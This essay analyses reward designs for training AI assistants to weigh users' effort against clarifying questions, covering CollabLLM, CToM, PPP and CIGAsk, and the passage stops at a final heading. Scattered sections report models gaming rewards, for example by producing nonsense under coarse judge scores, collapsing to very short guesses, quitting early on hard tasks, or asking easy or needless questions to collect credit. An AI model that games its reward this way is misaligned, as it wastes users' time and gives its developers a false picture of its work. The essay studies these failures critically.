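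The judge's instructions reserve the top mark, 3 out of 3, for an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions". The marks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so each step up is worth 0.5, as much as saving 1,000 tokens on a coding task or 5,000 on a document task. A question about a column name is relevant to a spreadsheet task, so the word "relevant", which should exclude pointless questions, doesn't exclude this one. The judge isn't instructed to check whether the assistant could have found the answer itself.

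Wu and colleagues also tested the coding-trained model on questions about short stories, some ambiguous and some clear. After training, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. The judge may not be responsible for the increase in needless asking, because look-ahead also rewards questions and the coding tasks often began with something missing.

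When Zeng and colleagues encouraged their assistant to ask more questions, its task score fell in math, coding and writing. *CollabBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for models that collaborate with different kinds of partners, combines a reward for communicating with judgments of quality, to discourage "excessive but uninformative communication".

*How CollabLLM Redefines LLM Collaboration with Multi‑Turn Training*, by Volcano Engine Developer Services, reports that models in a reproduction of CollabLLM sometimes learned to produce nonsense or repetition when the judge's scores were too coarse. The developers reduced the problem by scoring task completion, interactivity and token count separately and filtering out badly formatted replies. Their more detailed interactivity score averages ratings for understanding, clarification and helpful suggestions. Because clarification makes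 up a third of that score, an assistant could still lose points when a request needs no clarifying.

### The study of 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the untrained, prompted or trained model, without knowing which. They first made notes that the assistant couldn't see, and the researchers told them not to paste these in all at once. They then had to complete at least eight exchanges with the assistant, rating it after every three.

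People spent 10.4 percent less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model and 15.6 percent less than with the prompted one. Wu and colleagues report that people spent 129 seconds less than with the untrained model, which implies a drop from about 21 minutes to 18 and a half. On ten-point scales, CollabLLM's average ratings exceeded those of the better of the two alternatives by only 0.12 for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction. The researchers' headline figure, a 17.6 percent increase in satisfaction, matches the percentage-point gap between the 56.9 percent of CollabLLM's users who rated their document at 9 or above and the 39.3 percent of the untrained model's users who did.

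Time is a much better measure of user labor than tokens, because it covers thinking as well as reading and typing. But it also includes waiting, and short replies arrive sooner, so part of the time saved may not be labor. The minimum of eight exchanges is a bigger problem, because an assistant that could have finished a 300-word post in two exchanges could not save users the other six. Users who had to keep talking may also have welcomed questions that would otherwise have annoyed them. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, possibly because some users had little left to ask for.

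The study therefore supports only the claim that people got through a required number of exchanges faster with CollabLLM and liked their documents at least as much. It didn't follow participants after the chat, when they might have to correct a blog post or rewrite it in their own voice. The instructions also told participants to ignore problems with merging text when they rated the assistant.

Some participants complained about repeated questions. One said the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over", and another said that CollabLLM "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". The researchers chose these comments as representative from 180 strengths and 180 weaknesses, but they don't report how common each complaint was. If a repeated question and its answer take 40 tokens, the token penalty for document tasks deducts 0.004 from the reward. Even a very small rise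 in the interactivity score would cancel that deduction, so training would discourage the repetition only if the judge recognized it and lowered the score.

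## Separate prices for turns, typing and reading

A single price per token barely penalizes a repeated question, because the question is short, even though it interrupts the user as much as any other. A developer can increase the penalty by also setting a price for each turn. Zeng and colleagues do this in Collaborative Theory of Mind (CToM), a method that trains an assistant to predict the user's reaction to a draft. Its reward sets one price for each message the user sends, another for the text the user types, and another for the text the user reads.

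### Ask, draft or commit

In each round, the assistant writes a short plan, then asks the user a question, drafts an answer, or commits. Committing submits the last draft the user saw and ends the conversation.

Before showing the user a new draft, the assistant writes the reply it expects from the user. A fixed set of rules searches that predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong" or "instead". If the rules find any, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times. The rules never check the draft itself, so whether the assistant revises depends entirely on its prediction.

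In one writing task, an ordinary model showed the user three long drafts, and the user had to correct it twice. CToM asked about the tone, predicted that the user would object to a weak section on Ultron, and rewrote the section before showing the user a draft. The user accepted the first draft they saw.

During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones. The assistant learns to predict these replies as well as learning from the reward. On coding tasks, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 on a 100-point scale. The hidden drafts don't add to the effort charge.

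### What a turn costs

Zeng and colleagues measure the effort of a conversation as

effort = 0.5·n/N + 0.1·min(1, ℓᵤ/Bᵤ) + 0.4·min(1, ℓₐ/Bₐ)

Here n is the number of user messages, and ℓᵤ and ℓₐ are the numbers of visible tokens the user and the assistant write over the whole conversation. N is the maximum number of assistant turns, and Bᵤ and Bₐ are token budgets. The opening request is part of every attempt, so it doesn't affect which attempt costs more.

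One more user message adds 0.5/N to the effort, and one more assistant token adds 0.4/Bₐ. A user turn therefore costs as much as 1.25·Bₐ/N assistant tokens, before counting the words in it. The limits differ by task, and so do the exchange rates:

| | Math | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum assistant turns (N) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Budget for user tokens (Bᵤ) | 332 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget for assistant tokens (Bₐ) | 1,024 | 600 | 900 |
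| One user turn, in assistant tokens | 320 | 125 | 187.5 |
| One user token, in assistant tokens | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The weights are the same for every task, so the price of a turn is higher in math only because the limits are different. Still, the price is roughly sensible. At the speeds used earlier, a person reads 125 tokens in 23 seconds. The average user reply in coding was 27 tokens, which takes about 30 seconds to type. In math and writing, the price of a turn is somewhat higher than the time it takes to type an average reply, which leaves a little time for thinking.

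This price also fixes a problem in the script example, where a single token price favored asking questions one at a time because that used 250 fewer tokens than asking them all at once. At CToM's coding prices, the three extra turns cost as much as 375 assistant tokens, so asking all at once costs less.

The price of typing makes less sense. The user's replies made up only 5 to 13 percent of the visible text in CToM's conversations, depending on the task, so a pooled count mostly measures the assistant's output. That is a good reason to price the user's text separately. The price should be higher than for reading, since a token takes six times as long to type as to read, but CToM sets it lower. In coding, a typed token is priced at less than a tenth of a token the user reads. If a user types a 270-token answer, which takes about five minutes, the turn and the text together are priced the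 same as 145 assistant tokens, which take 27 seconds to read.

### Free text past the budget

The paper calls Bᵤ and Bₐ per-turn budgets, but the formula compares them with totals for the whole conversation, so a long conversation can easily exceed them. On writing tasks, CToM showed the user an average of 960 tokens, against a budget of 900. The simpler assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained without private drafts averaged 2,255 tokens on math, more than twice the budget of 1,024.

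Once a conversation passes the budget for assistant tokens, only turns and the user's own text still add to the effort. A single writing draft can run to 1,536 tokens, enough to use up the whole budget. A second draft of that length would take nearly five minutes to read but add no more to the effort than a one-line reply. The assistant could also write any amount of extra text to avoid a turn.

The budget for user text has a similar effect on bundled questions. However much the user types, the charge for it can't exceed 0.1, the same as the charge for 150 assistant tokens in coding. In the script example, suppose the assistant asks all four questions in one message and still writes 400 tokens in total. This saves 200 charged tokens compared with asking once, even though the budget caps the longer conversation at 600. The needless questions therefore reduce the total charge, however long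 the user's answer is.

### How a weight of 0.01 can steer training

The effort charge enters the reward with a very small weight:

reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

An extra turn in math lowers the reward by 0.00125, and the greatest possible effort lowers it by 0.01. These amounts look too small to matter next to a task score that runs from 0 to 1. But the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does more than compare each attempt with its group's average. It also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

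advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training favors attempts with a positive advantage. CToM uses groups of four attempts. If three attempts at a math problem succeed and one fails, all with the same effort, the failed attempt gets an advantage of −1.5 and the others get 0.5 each. If all four succeed but one takes an extra turn, the rewards differ by only 0.00125. The standard deviation is also tiny, so the longer attempt still gets −1.5, and training discourages the extra turn as strongly as it discouraged the failure.

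A smaller weight wouldn't change this, because the weight cancels when the formula divides by the standard deviation. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) notes this effect in training, where a small bonus for certain patterns of reasoning ranks responses that all give the same answer. *CONCUR* (2026), a paper on combining rewards, makes the same point about groups in which every response already has the top score.

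When the task scores differ, the charge has almost no effect. If two attempts succeed and two fail, an extra turn changes an attempt's advantage by about 0.002. The effect of the 0.01 weight therefore varies by group, from negligible to decisive. The relative weights of turns, typing and reading stay the same, because the division rescales all three equally.

Ties are common in math because each answer is either right or wrong. If an assistant had an 80 percent chance of solving every problem, all four attempts would succeed 41 percent of the time, and a mixture of easy and hard problems would produce even more ties. Ties are rare in writing because the score measures overlap with a reference text. The charge may still have an effect in writing if an extra turn makes no difference to the score on average, because random differences in score cancel out over many groups but the charge does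 not.

### Guessing when the guess is usually right

Rescaling can encourage an assistant to guess too early even when a question's price is far below its value. In the earlier example, the user asks to move a meeting to "next Friday", and the assistant is 70 percent sure which Friday they mean. Asking raises the chance of success by 0.3, while the turn it takes costs 0.0008 at CToM's coding prices.

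Suppose the assistant asks in two of the four attempts and guesses the likelier date in the other two. The guess is right in 70 percent of groups, so all four attempts succeed and the guessing attempts score higher because their penalty is smaller. Guessing then gets an advantage of 0.87 and asking gets −0.87. In the other 30 percent, the guesses fail and the two numbers swap. Asking averages −0.35, so training pushes the assistant toward guessing.

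In this simplified case, training favors asking over guessing only if the guess is wrong more than half the time, which is equivalent to a penalty of half a success per question. This holds however small the actual penalty is. In practice, attempts also differ in length for unrelated reasons, which makes the ranking within tied groups noisier and probably weakens the effect.

CToM's behavior is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. In coding, questions made up 27 percent of decisions for a version trained without the effort charge or the prediction objective, and 3 percent for the full version. Either change could have caused the drop. The full version also passed slightly more tests, so asking fewer questions didn't visibly hurt its results. An assistant that shows a draft can learn from the user's objections instead of asking, but the user then has to read a program to find out what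 is wrong with it.

### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts fail, the one with the smallest penalty gets the highest advantage. An assistant that can end the conversation at any time may therefore learn to give up early on hard tasks.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on math with a weight of 0.9 on a correct answer and 0.1 on a response of under 200 tokens. When no answer in a group is correct, a short response earns the full advantage, however low the weight on brevity. One model's responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, little more than a guess. It solved 21 percent of problems in at least one of four tries, compared with 63 percent for the same model trained only on correctness.

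Another test added a reward for final answers that were negative numbers. Lowering the weight on that reward delayed a smaller model's collapse but didn't prevent it. The larger model didn't collapse in the same test at a weight of 0.1, so collapse isn't inevitable. CToM didn't collapse either, and its task scores rose during training.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) can't show that a small length penalty on wrong answers makes accuracy collapse. When the researchers applied a length term with a weight of 0.01 to wrong answers, a small model's accuracy fell from 88.8 to 65.8 percent. But accuracy also collapsed in one of their two runs without the term, to 59.6 percent. And their printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of the penalty described in the text.

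One remedy is to reward low effort only when the model completes the task. Li and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a short correct answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 0 for any wrong one. The larger model solved 58 percent of problems in at least one of four tries, and its responses were 44 percent shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone.

In a conversation, this rule gives an assistant that fails after asking five questions the same score as one that fails immediately, although the first has wasted more of the user's time. The rule also leaves the tied successes unchanged, so a lucky guess still beats asking a question.

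Another remedy is to change how advantages are divided. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to zoom into large photographs. They divide all advantages in a training batch by the same number, because dividing group by group would cancel a weight they want to keep. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so a developer could apply the weight after normalizing. Leaving out the division may reduce performance. In *CONCUR*, the version without it scored more than six points below the reference method on math.

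With a common divisor of 0.3, the extra turn in the all-successful math group would get an advantage of −0.003 instead of −1.5. The weight of 0.01 would then have the small effect its size suggests, and would probably be too small. If a half-minute reply is worth 0.01 of success, as in the earlier examples, the weight for coding should be about 0.12.

### What changed without the charge

Zeng and colleagues trained four versions of CToM, using only the effort charge, only the prediction objective, both, or neither. The table shows the results for coding and writing. The replies exclude the opening request.

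| Training | Coding: tests passed | Coding: user replies | Writing: overlap score | Writing: user replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge and prediction | 51.1% | 2.57 | 19.1 | 3.89 |
| Prediction only | 54.4% | 2.98 | 19.2 | 5.00 |
| Charge only | 47.0% | 2.78 | 18.0 | 4.69 |
| Neither | 48.1% | 3.29 | 18.1 | 4.79 |

In every comparison here, the charge lowered the number of user replies, and the score was slightly lower too. In coding, the drop in replies is much larger than its sampling error, but the drop in score is not. Sampling error leaves out chance differences between training runs, which matter here because each version was trained only once. In math, removing the charge from the full version left the number of replies at about 2.2 in conversations that had any.

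In writing tasks, the charge alone barely reduced the number of replies, but combined with prediction it removed more than one reply per conversation. This may be because an assistant that can predict an objection can avoid a turn without making the document worse.

The value of the charge depends on the task. In coding, the user typed 9 more tokens and read 67 more with the version trained without the charge, which is about 23 seconds of extra work. At the earlier rate of 0.02 per minute, that work is worth less than 0.01, but this version scored 0.034 higher. If the difference in scores is real, the charge did more harm than good in coding.

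On writing tasks, removing the charge added nearly two minutes of typing and reading, worth about 0.04, and raised the score by only 0.001. The charge looks well worth having there, although a point of text overlap isn't directly comparable with a point of tests passed.

### A baseline that stopped at the first draft

The simpler assistant seems to be a warning about joint charges. It had the same reward as CToM, and its instructions were to ask clarifying questions before writing. But in every conversation about a writing task, it submitted its first draft without asking anything.

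But the untrained model did the same when given the same instructions, so the experiment provides no evidence that the charge caused this behavior. GRPO can only compare behaviors that appear among its attempts. If all four attempts submit a draft immediately, training can't reward a longer conversation, whatever the charge per turn.

This model's average number of turns rose from 1.65 before training to 2.01 afterwards in coding, and from 1.23 to 2.16 in math. Its visible text in math also rose, from 1,104 tokens to 2,255, though the budget exempted much of the additional text from the charge. Evidently, a joint charge doesn't necessarily shorten conversations when longer ones succeed more often.

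### Telling the assistant the prices

CToM builds one set of penalties into the assistant. Berant and colleagues trained a model that instead gets its penalties from the prompt. The penalty is α points of accuracy for each question and β points for each word of the final answer. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5, which makes nine combinations.

The model had four strategies. It could answer immediately or ask one question first, and in either case its answer could guess what the user meant or cover several interpretations. For each training question and pair of prices, the researchers found the strategy with the highest average reward across everything the user might have meant. They then trained the model to imitate the best conversations that used this strategy, and repeated the process twice with the improved model.

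Averaging over the possible meanings avoids the problem in the meeting example. Nothing rescales the rewards within a tied group, so a price of 2 always means two points of accuracy. But the researchers treated every interpretation as equally likely. If there are two interpretations and the model's guess is right 95 percent of the time, asking a question raises accuracy by 5 points, but this method would count it as 50. A model trained this way may ask too many questions when one meaning is much more common.

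The tests used general-knowledge questions, such as the one about Louisville's basketball titles, and questions about company reports. In the company reports, the assistant could see a table that the user couldn't. A user might ask for the carrying amount of long-term debt without knowing that the table covers two years. These are the results for the ambiguous questions, averaged over all the prices:

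| Policy | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: reward | Company reports: accuracy | Company reports: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with prices in the prompt | 16.2 | −34.5 | 55.3 | 11.5 |
| Always answer directly | 14.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| Always ask, then answer | 16.3 | −9.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Trained with the prices | **19.9** | **6.6** | **65.7** | **54.3** |

The trained model beat both fixed rules on accuracy and reward. Some of the gain comes from better answers and questions, since training covered the wording as well as the choice of strategy. On company reports, the model asked a question in 43 percent of conversations with ambiguous requests and 21 percent of those with clear ones. It also responded sensibly to prices that were not used in training, asking less as α rose.

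The model's choices in individual cases were less reliable than these averages suggest. Berant and colleagues looked for requests where raising α from 0 to 20 should change whether the best strategy includes a question. The model made the right change for 45 percent of these requests about general knowledge and 62 percent of those about company reports. So a user who raised α would get fewer questions, but the assistant would often drop the wrong ones.

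Newer models may need less training to follow a stated price. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often as their price rose, but its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, asked them less often, falling from 34 percent of conversations to 22. Gemini 3 Flash still covered several interpretations in well over half of its answers, even when the price per word was high, and its average reward on ambiguous questions was −19.9.

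### Who should set the exchange rate

The rewards assign widely different costs to a user turn. The table shows the cost, in assistant tokens, of a turn with a 27-token reply, the average length in CToM's coding conversations.

| Reward | Cost of the turn, in assistant tokens |
|---|---|
| CollabLLM, if it counts the user's tokens | 27 |
| CToM: coding | 127 |
| CToM: writing | 191 |
| CToM: math | 341 |
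| Berant and colleagues, depending on the stated prices | 0 to 267 |

At the typing and reading speeds given earlier, typing the reply takes as long as reading 162 tokens. CToM's prices for coding and writing are fairly close to that figure, but neither Zeng and colleagues nor Berant and colleagues derived their prices from the time people spent. No single figure would suit everyone, either. Berant and colleagues point out that a list of possible answers is awkward on a small screen or when read aloud, while a driver who can't take in a long answer may be happy to answer a question.

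Even the price of a turn combines several costs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent with separate prices for notifying a person, the person's response time, each period a task remains unfinished and each search the agent makes itself. Someone who has delegated a job and started another would put a high price on being notified and perhaps a low one on delay, while someone waiting at the keyboard might do the opposite, even though both would type the same reply.

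The user is usually the right person to set these prices, because nearly all of them concern the user's own time. At the list price used earlier, the provider's cost for 1,000 tokens equals the value of about five seconds of the user's time. The provider can add its computing cost to the reward, but it has no special knowledge of whether a particular user would rather read a page or answer a question.

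The provider's interests can also differ from the user's. A company that runs a customer-service assistant pays for the tokens but not for its customers' time, so it has a reason to price that time too low. At work, an employer may pay for both the tokens and the employee's time, which gives it a better claim to set the price.

Few people could say how many points of accuracy a question is worth to them, but they could describe their situation. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing details, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user. When told that the user was a busy executive, the agent asked fewer questions and gained more from each one, but had a lower pass rate.

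Users could also set a limit, such as two questions per task. A limit is easier to understand than a price, but the customer-service tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that the same limit hurts some models much more than others.

An assistant might also infer the prices from a user's past behavior, which Berant and colleagues leave to future work. Such inferences could easily be wrong. If a conscientious user answers every question, the assistant may infer that the user places little value on their time, and would then ask them even more questions.

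Training has to preserve the prices, however the assistant learns them. Suppose a developer trained it with GRPO on many simulated users, some of whom care ten times as much as others about effort relative to success. In any group where all the attempts succeeded, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would remove that difference, and training would push the assistant equally hard toward fewer turns for both kinds of user.

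## Charging for the work behind a question or a wrong guess

A price per turn, even one tailored to the user, is nearly the same for "Which currency?" and "Which function causes the bug?", because each takes one short message to ask and about one word to answer. But the user can name the currency in half a minute, while finding the function might take forty minutes of debugging. If the user's time is worth 0.02 per minute, as in the earlier examples, the first question costs the user 0.01 and the second 0.80. At CToM's coding prices, the charges differ only by the few extra words in the second question.

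Sun and colleagues' training method, PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), penalizes the assistant's questions according to where the user would have to look for the answers.

### Easy, wasted and laborious questions

PPP trains agents in an environment called UserVille. A language model first rewrites a precise request as a vague one. In the software tasks, this shortens the average request from 194 words to 11. The agent sees only the vague version, but the simulated user also has the precise one and uses it to classify each of the agent's questions. A question is low-effort if the precise request contains the answer, and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as exploring the code. A question is medium-effort if the precise request doesn't answer it and the user thinks about it before replying with something like "I don't know".

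The reward is the sum of three scores, for success, effort and following the user's preferences. The effort score deducts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and adds 0.05 if every question was low-effort. At 0.02 per minute of the user's time, the deductions equal five and twenty-five minutes. Sun and colleagues chose the deductions by trying different settings and did not time any users.

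In the script example, the charges for the three high-effort questions about column names would total 1.5, more than a correct script is worth. Asking questions one at a time, which scored well under a token charge, would therefore earn nothing.

Low-effort questions carry no penalty of their own, however many the agent asks, but the preference score sometimes adds one. When a simulated user dislikes questions, asking any lowers the score by 1, as much as complete success adds. Another simulated user wants at least three questions. If the user has no preference about questions, the agent can ask ten easy ones without penalty, even if answering them takes five minutes.

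### The wrong-guess rule

UserVille rates a whole session by the question that takes the most effort to answer. It also rates a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

With a penalty for wrong guesses, this rule would remove the advantage of guessing. In the earlier example of moving a meeting, the user fixed a wrong date in the calendar, and a reward that checked only the final calendar gave guessing 1.00 and asking 0.99. Deducting 0.5 for each wrong guess would lower the average for guessing to 0.85. That penalty is too large for a twelve-minute repair, but the assistant would learn to ask. The developer would still have to check the date before the user corrected it.

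However, the rule seems to affect only the evaluation, which uses a separate score of 1 for a low-effort session and 0 for any other. The training reward penalizes individual questions, so an agent that asks none avoids those penalties. Wrong guesses still lower its reward because the success term grades the agent's own work.

An agent could also avoid the rule by asking one easy question before it guesses. The user would have just as much to fix, but the session would still count as low-effort. After training, the software agent asked a question in every session that began with a vague request, up from half before training. The rule could therefore lower the untrained model's score but would hardly affect the trained model's, so some of the improvement may come from asking any question, however easy.

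### Penalties that disappear

PPP clips each reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. The table shows the effect of clipping when success is all or nothing, and it leaves out the preference score.

| Outcome | Reward before clipping | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Success after one low-effort question | 1.05 | 1 |
| Success after one medium-effort question | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success after one high-effort question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
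| Success after two high-effort questions | 0 | 0 |
| Failure after one low-effort question | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failure after one high-effort question | −0.50 | 0 |
| Failure after five high-effort questions | −2.50 | 0 |
| Failure without asking, if the wrong-guess rule cost 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |

An agent that fails after asking the user to do five debugging tasks gets the same reward as one that fails after asking for only one. Adding the wrong-guess rule to the training reward would not change this either, because a wrong guess already scores zero. The rule could matter only where an incorrect answer gets partial credit.

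Clipping also distorts the penalty for a high-effort question. Suppose such a question raises the chance of success from p to q. The penalty applies only when the agent succeeds, so asking changes the expected reward from p to 0.5q. Asking therefore increases the expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of success.

This discourages some questions that are worth asking. If five minutes of the user's work, valued at 0.10, would raise the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent, the pair has a net gain of 0.20, but the expected reward falls from 0.50 to 0.40. On a hard task, it can also encourage questions that are not worth asking. If twenty-five minutes of work would raise the chance from 10 to 25 percent, the pair has a net loss of 0.35, but the expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

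The upper limit has a better effect because PPP gives a lucky guess and a success after an easy question the same reward of 1, so neither gains an advantage. Under CToM's reward, a lucky guess beat a question whenever all the attempts succeeded, because group normalization magnified the small penalty for asking. When guesses fail under PPP, the attempts that asked get a higher reward. If a guess is right 70 percent of the time and half the attempts in each group ask, asking has an average advantage of about 0.3 under PPP, compared with −0.35 under CToM's reward.

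These calculations assume that PPP also clips the rewards that go into the group average. The printed formula clips only the reward of the attempt being scored, so taken literally, it could favor failure. If four attempts failed after a high-effort question and four failed without asking, the group average would be −0.25 while every clipped reward was 0, and all eight failures would receive a positive advantage. The training code may not work this way.

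### Results with simulated and real users

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on the two tasks mentioned earlier, web research and finding the functions to edit in a codebase. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated the user.

With the full reward, 75.6 percent of software sessions were low-effort, compared with 37.8 percent when the researchers removed only the effort score. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the effort score, at 56.3 compared with 53.4 without it.

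The difference was much smaller in research, at 47.7 percent versus 44.8 percent. Clipping may be part of the reason, because it means failed runs receive no effort penalty, and the trained agents answered only about a quarter of the research questions correctly. The software task gives partial credit, so the penalty can lower the reward on more of its runs.

A preliminary experiment measured how the penalties and the bonus changed the number of questions per session. A good question here is a low-effort one.

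| Effort reward | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties cut bad questions from 2.26 per session to 0.08, but they also removed more than two thirds of the good ones. The bonus restored some of these. Sun and colleagues don't report success rates for these three settings, so it's unclear whether losing good questions mattered.

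The agent also asked questions on a task it hadn't trained on, which was to fix the bug as well as find it. With vague requests, it solved about 36 of 100 problems, up from 29 before training. With precise requests, the number fell slightly, from about 56 to 53.

Thirty-three programmers then tried PPP's agent, the untrained model and GPT-5 on real software problems. PPP's average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5, though GPT-5 solved more of the problems (85 percent against 71). In 79 percent of sessions, people said PPP's agent asked roughly the right number of questions. Some still complained that it asked generic or repeated questions and went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

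The study also found a problem with the effort classes. High-effort questions stayed rare throughout training in simulation, but real participants reported more of them from the PPP agent than from the other two. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort. Participants reported this effort even though the interface showed them the full problem description and the correct fix, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users.

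### Answers that take work to produce

One likely source of the gap is that UserVille treats an answer as easy if it appears in the precise request. Whoever wrote that request had already done the work of finding the answer, but someone who writes an 11-word complaint may not have.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the user reports a confusing error after removing a column from a table of astronomical data. The agent can't reproduce the error and asks exactly which steps led to it. The simulated user explains in about 65 words that the error appears after someone overrides an internal setting and then removes a particular column. UserVille rates the question as low-effort. A real user would need over a minute and a half to type that reply, and might first need an hour to work out the cause.

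Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, use a similar test to train a small model that asks questions before a separate agent fixes a software bug. They call a question answerable if the full bug report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. "Which Python version?" is typically answerable, while "What is the optimal version?" is not. But they found that answerable questions can still be a burden, such as a request for the user's whole process for building a PDF, including the commands, scripts and intermediate files.

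Before scoring answerability, Vijayvargiya and colleagues reject questions that the shortened report already answers. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by asking for information it already has. UserVille's low-effort class doesn't exclude these questions, so they can count as easy because the precise request contains the answers.

With the full reward, the agent fixed 36.8 percent of 250 bugs after asking an average of 3.0 questions. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the agent fixed 35.6 percent after an average of 5.1 questions. Removing the answerability score from the reward lowered the success rate to 24.4 percent, only slightly above the 22.4 percent the agent achieved with no questions. Answerability probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent.

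### Rewarding questions for information

A developer can also reward a question for what the answer contributes. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do this in a method called CIGAsk. After each reply from the simulated user, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply:

information credit = 0.3 × (log probability with the reply − log probability without it)

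If the reply raises the probability from 20 to 80 percent, the credit is about 0.42. The method limits the credit for any one question to 0.6.

CIGAsk also penalizes guessing during training. It uses human labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. When a request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 reward for asking about it and loses 0.3 for not asking, even if it guesses the right answer. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request.

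In tests on questions about company finances, the trained model asked for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with only 17 percent without the ambiguity bonus and penalty. But it also asked for clarification on 26 percent of clear requests, and only 16 percent of the dataset is ambiguous. With that mix, the model would ask roughly 14 necessary questions and 22 unnecessary ones per 100 requests. A version built on a different model asked for clarification on only 3 percent of clear requests, so the method doesn't always produce so many unnecessary questions.

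Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, use a language model to judge how helpful the questions are. If a correct answer is worth 1, their reward is

reward for a correct answer = 1 + helpfulness × efficiency

Both factors run from 0 to 1, and the second term applies only if the model asked a question. Efficiency is 1 after one question and falls by 0.25 with each further question, reaching 0 at five. A wrong answer scores 0 regardless of what the model asked.

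Under this formula, the first question raises the model's reward. Answering a clear request correctly earns 1, but asking a needless question first earns 1.2 if the judge rates the question only 0.2 for helpfulness. In a separate test, the trained model asked a question in response to about 29 percent of clear requests and about 49 percent of ambiguous ones, compared with 4 percent and 15 percent for GPT-4o.

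The efficiency factor does limit the number of questions. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the average number of turns on math problems rose from 1.8 to 2.6. When they rewarded efficiency but not helpfulness, accuracy fell from 32.7 to 25.1 percent because the model answered too early.

Both methods leave out the work a user does to answer a question. "Which function causes the bug?" could earn a large information credit because the reply nearly solves the problem. The helpfulness judge's instructions cover whether a message fits the user's intent, is useful and is clear, but they don't mention effort. Neither method measures the work of fixing a wrong guess. CIGAsk's penalty for guessing is 0.3 whether the mistake takes a minute or a day to fix.

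The omission doesn't show up in these studies because the simulated users already know what they want. CIGAsk's simulated user replies briefly from a hidden statement of the user's intent, and never has to open a file or call a colleague to find the answer.

### Whether a model can judge human effort

PPP at least tries to account for this work, but it relies on a language model to recognize it. A skeptic could object that a model that never gets tired or bored has no basis for judging how much effort a question takes a person to answer.

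The evidence from customer service is fairly encouraging. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used for their attention cost agreed with human annotators on 90 percent of held-out comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Simple counts were worse at predicting which of two conversations people would find more tiring. When the conversations had different numbers of questions, people found the one with more questions more tiring only 62.5 percent of the time. When the numbers were equal, they found the one with more words in its questions more tiring 56.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. However, the annotators hadn't answered the questions themselves.

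*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's workload forecasts with ratings from 162 people, who drafted emails, shopped on a website or talked with an AI agent and then filled in a standard NASA workload questionnaire. The model came closest to the human ratings when it played a particular person and carried out the task itself. Even then, people and the model responded differently to some sources of workload, such as the difficulty of the task or the burden added by its presentation. A simulated user that only reads and classifies a question may therefore miss work that it would detect if it tried to find the answer.

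Simulated users are also more cooperative than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks (2026)* reports that when GPT-4o played the user, only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 15 percent of real people's. Another simulator included nearly twice as many details, such as ID numbers, in each message as people did. An agent trained with such users can learn to ask for details that real users don't have at hand.

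The choice of simulator also affects effort scores in UserVille. The same trained agent had between 74.9 and 89.5 percent low-effort sessions depending on which model played the user, while its accuracy varied by less than four points. That 15-point range is too large for the score to measure labor precisely. But the effort reward made a much larger difference, 38 points, so disagreement among these simulators is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

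The objection is therefore stronger against setting an exact penalty for each question than against sorting questions into broad classes. A judge can tell that debugging takes longer than naming a currency without knowing whether the debugging takes thirty minutes or forty. But the judge's impression shouldn't determine the size of the penalties. A developer could have people answer a sample of questions from each class, starting from the vague request and without seeing the solution, and set each class's penalty from the average time they took.

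## Costs that a joint charge can still miss

Timing real people would give a better estimate of how much to charge for a question, but a joint charge can only include work that someone has recorded. In most of the training experiments so far, the user was also a language model, so there was no human time to record. Imai and colleagues studied sessions with real people, and their data give some idea of what a token count captures.

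### What real sessions cost

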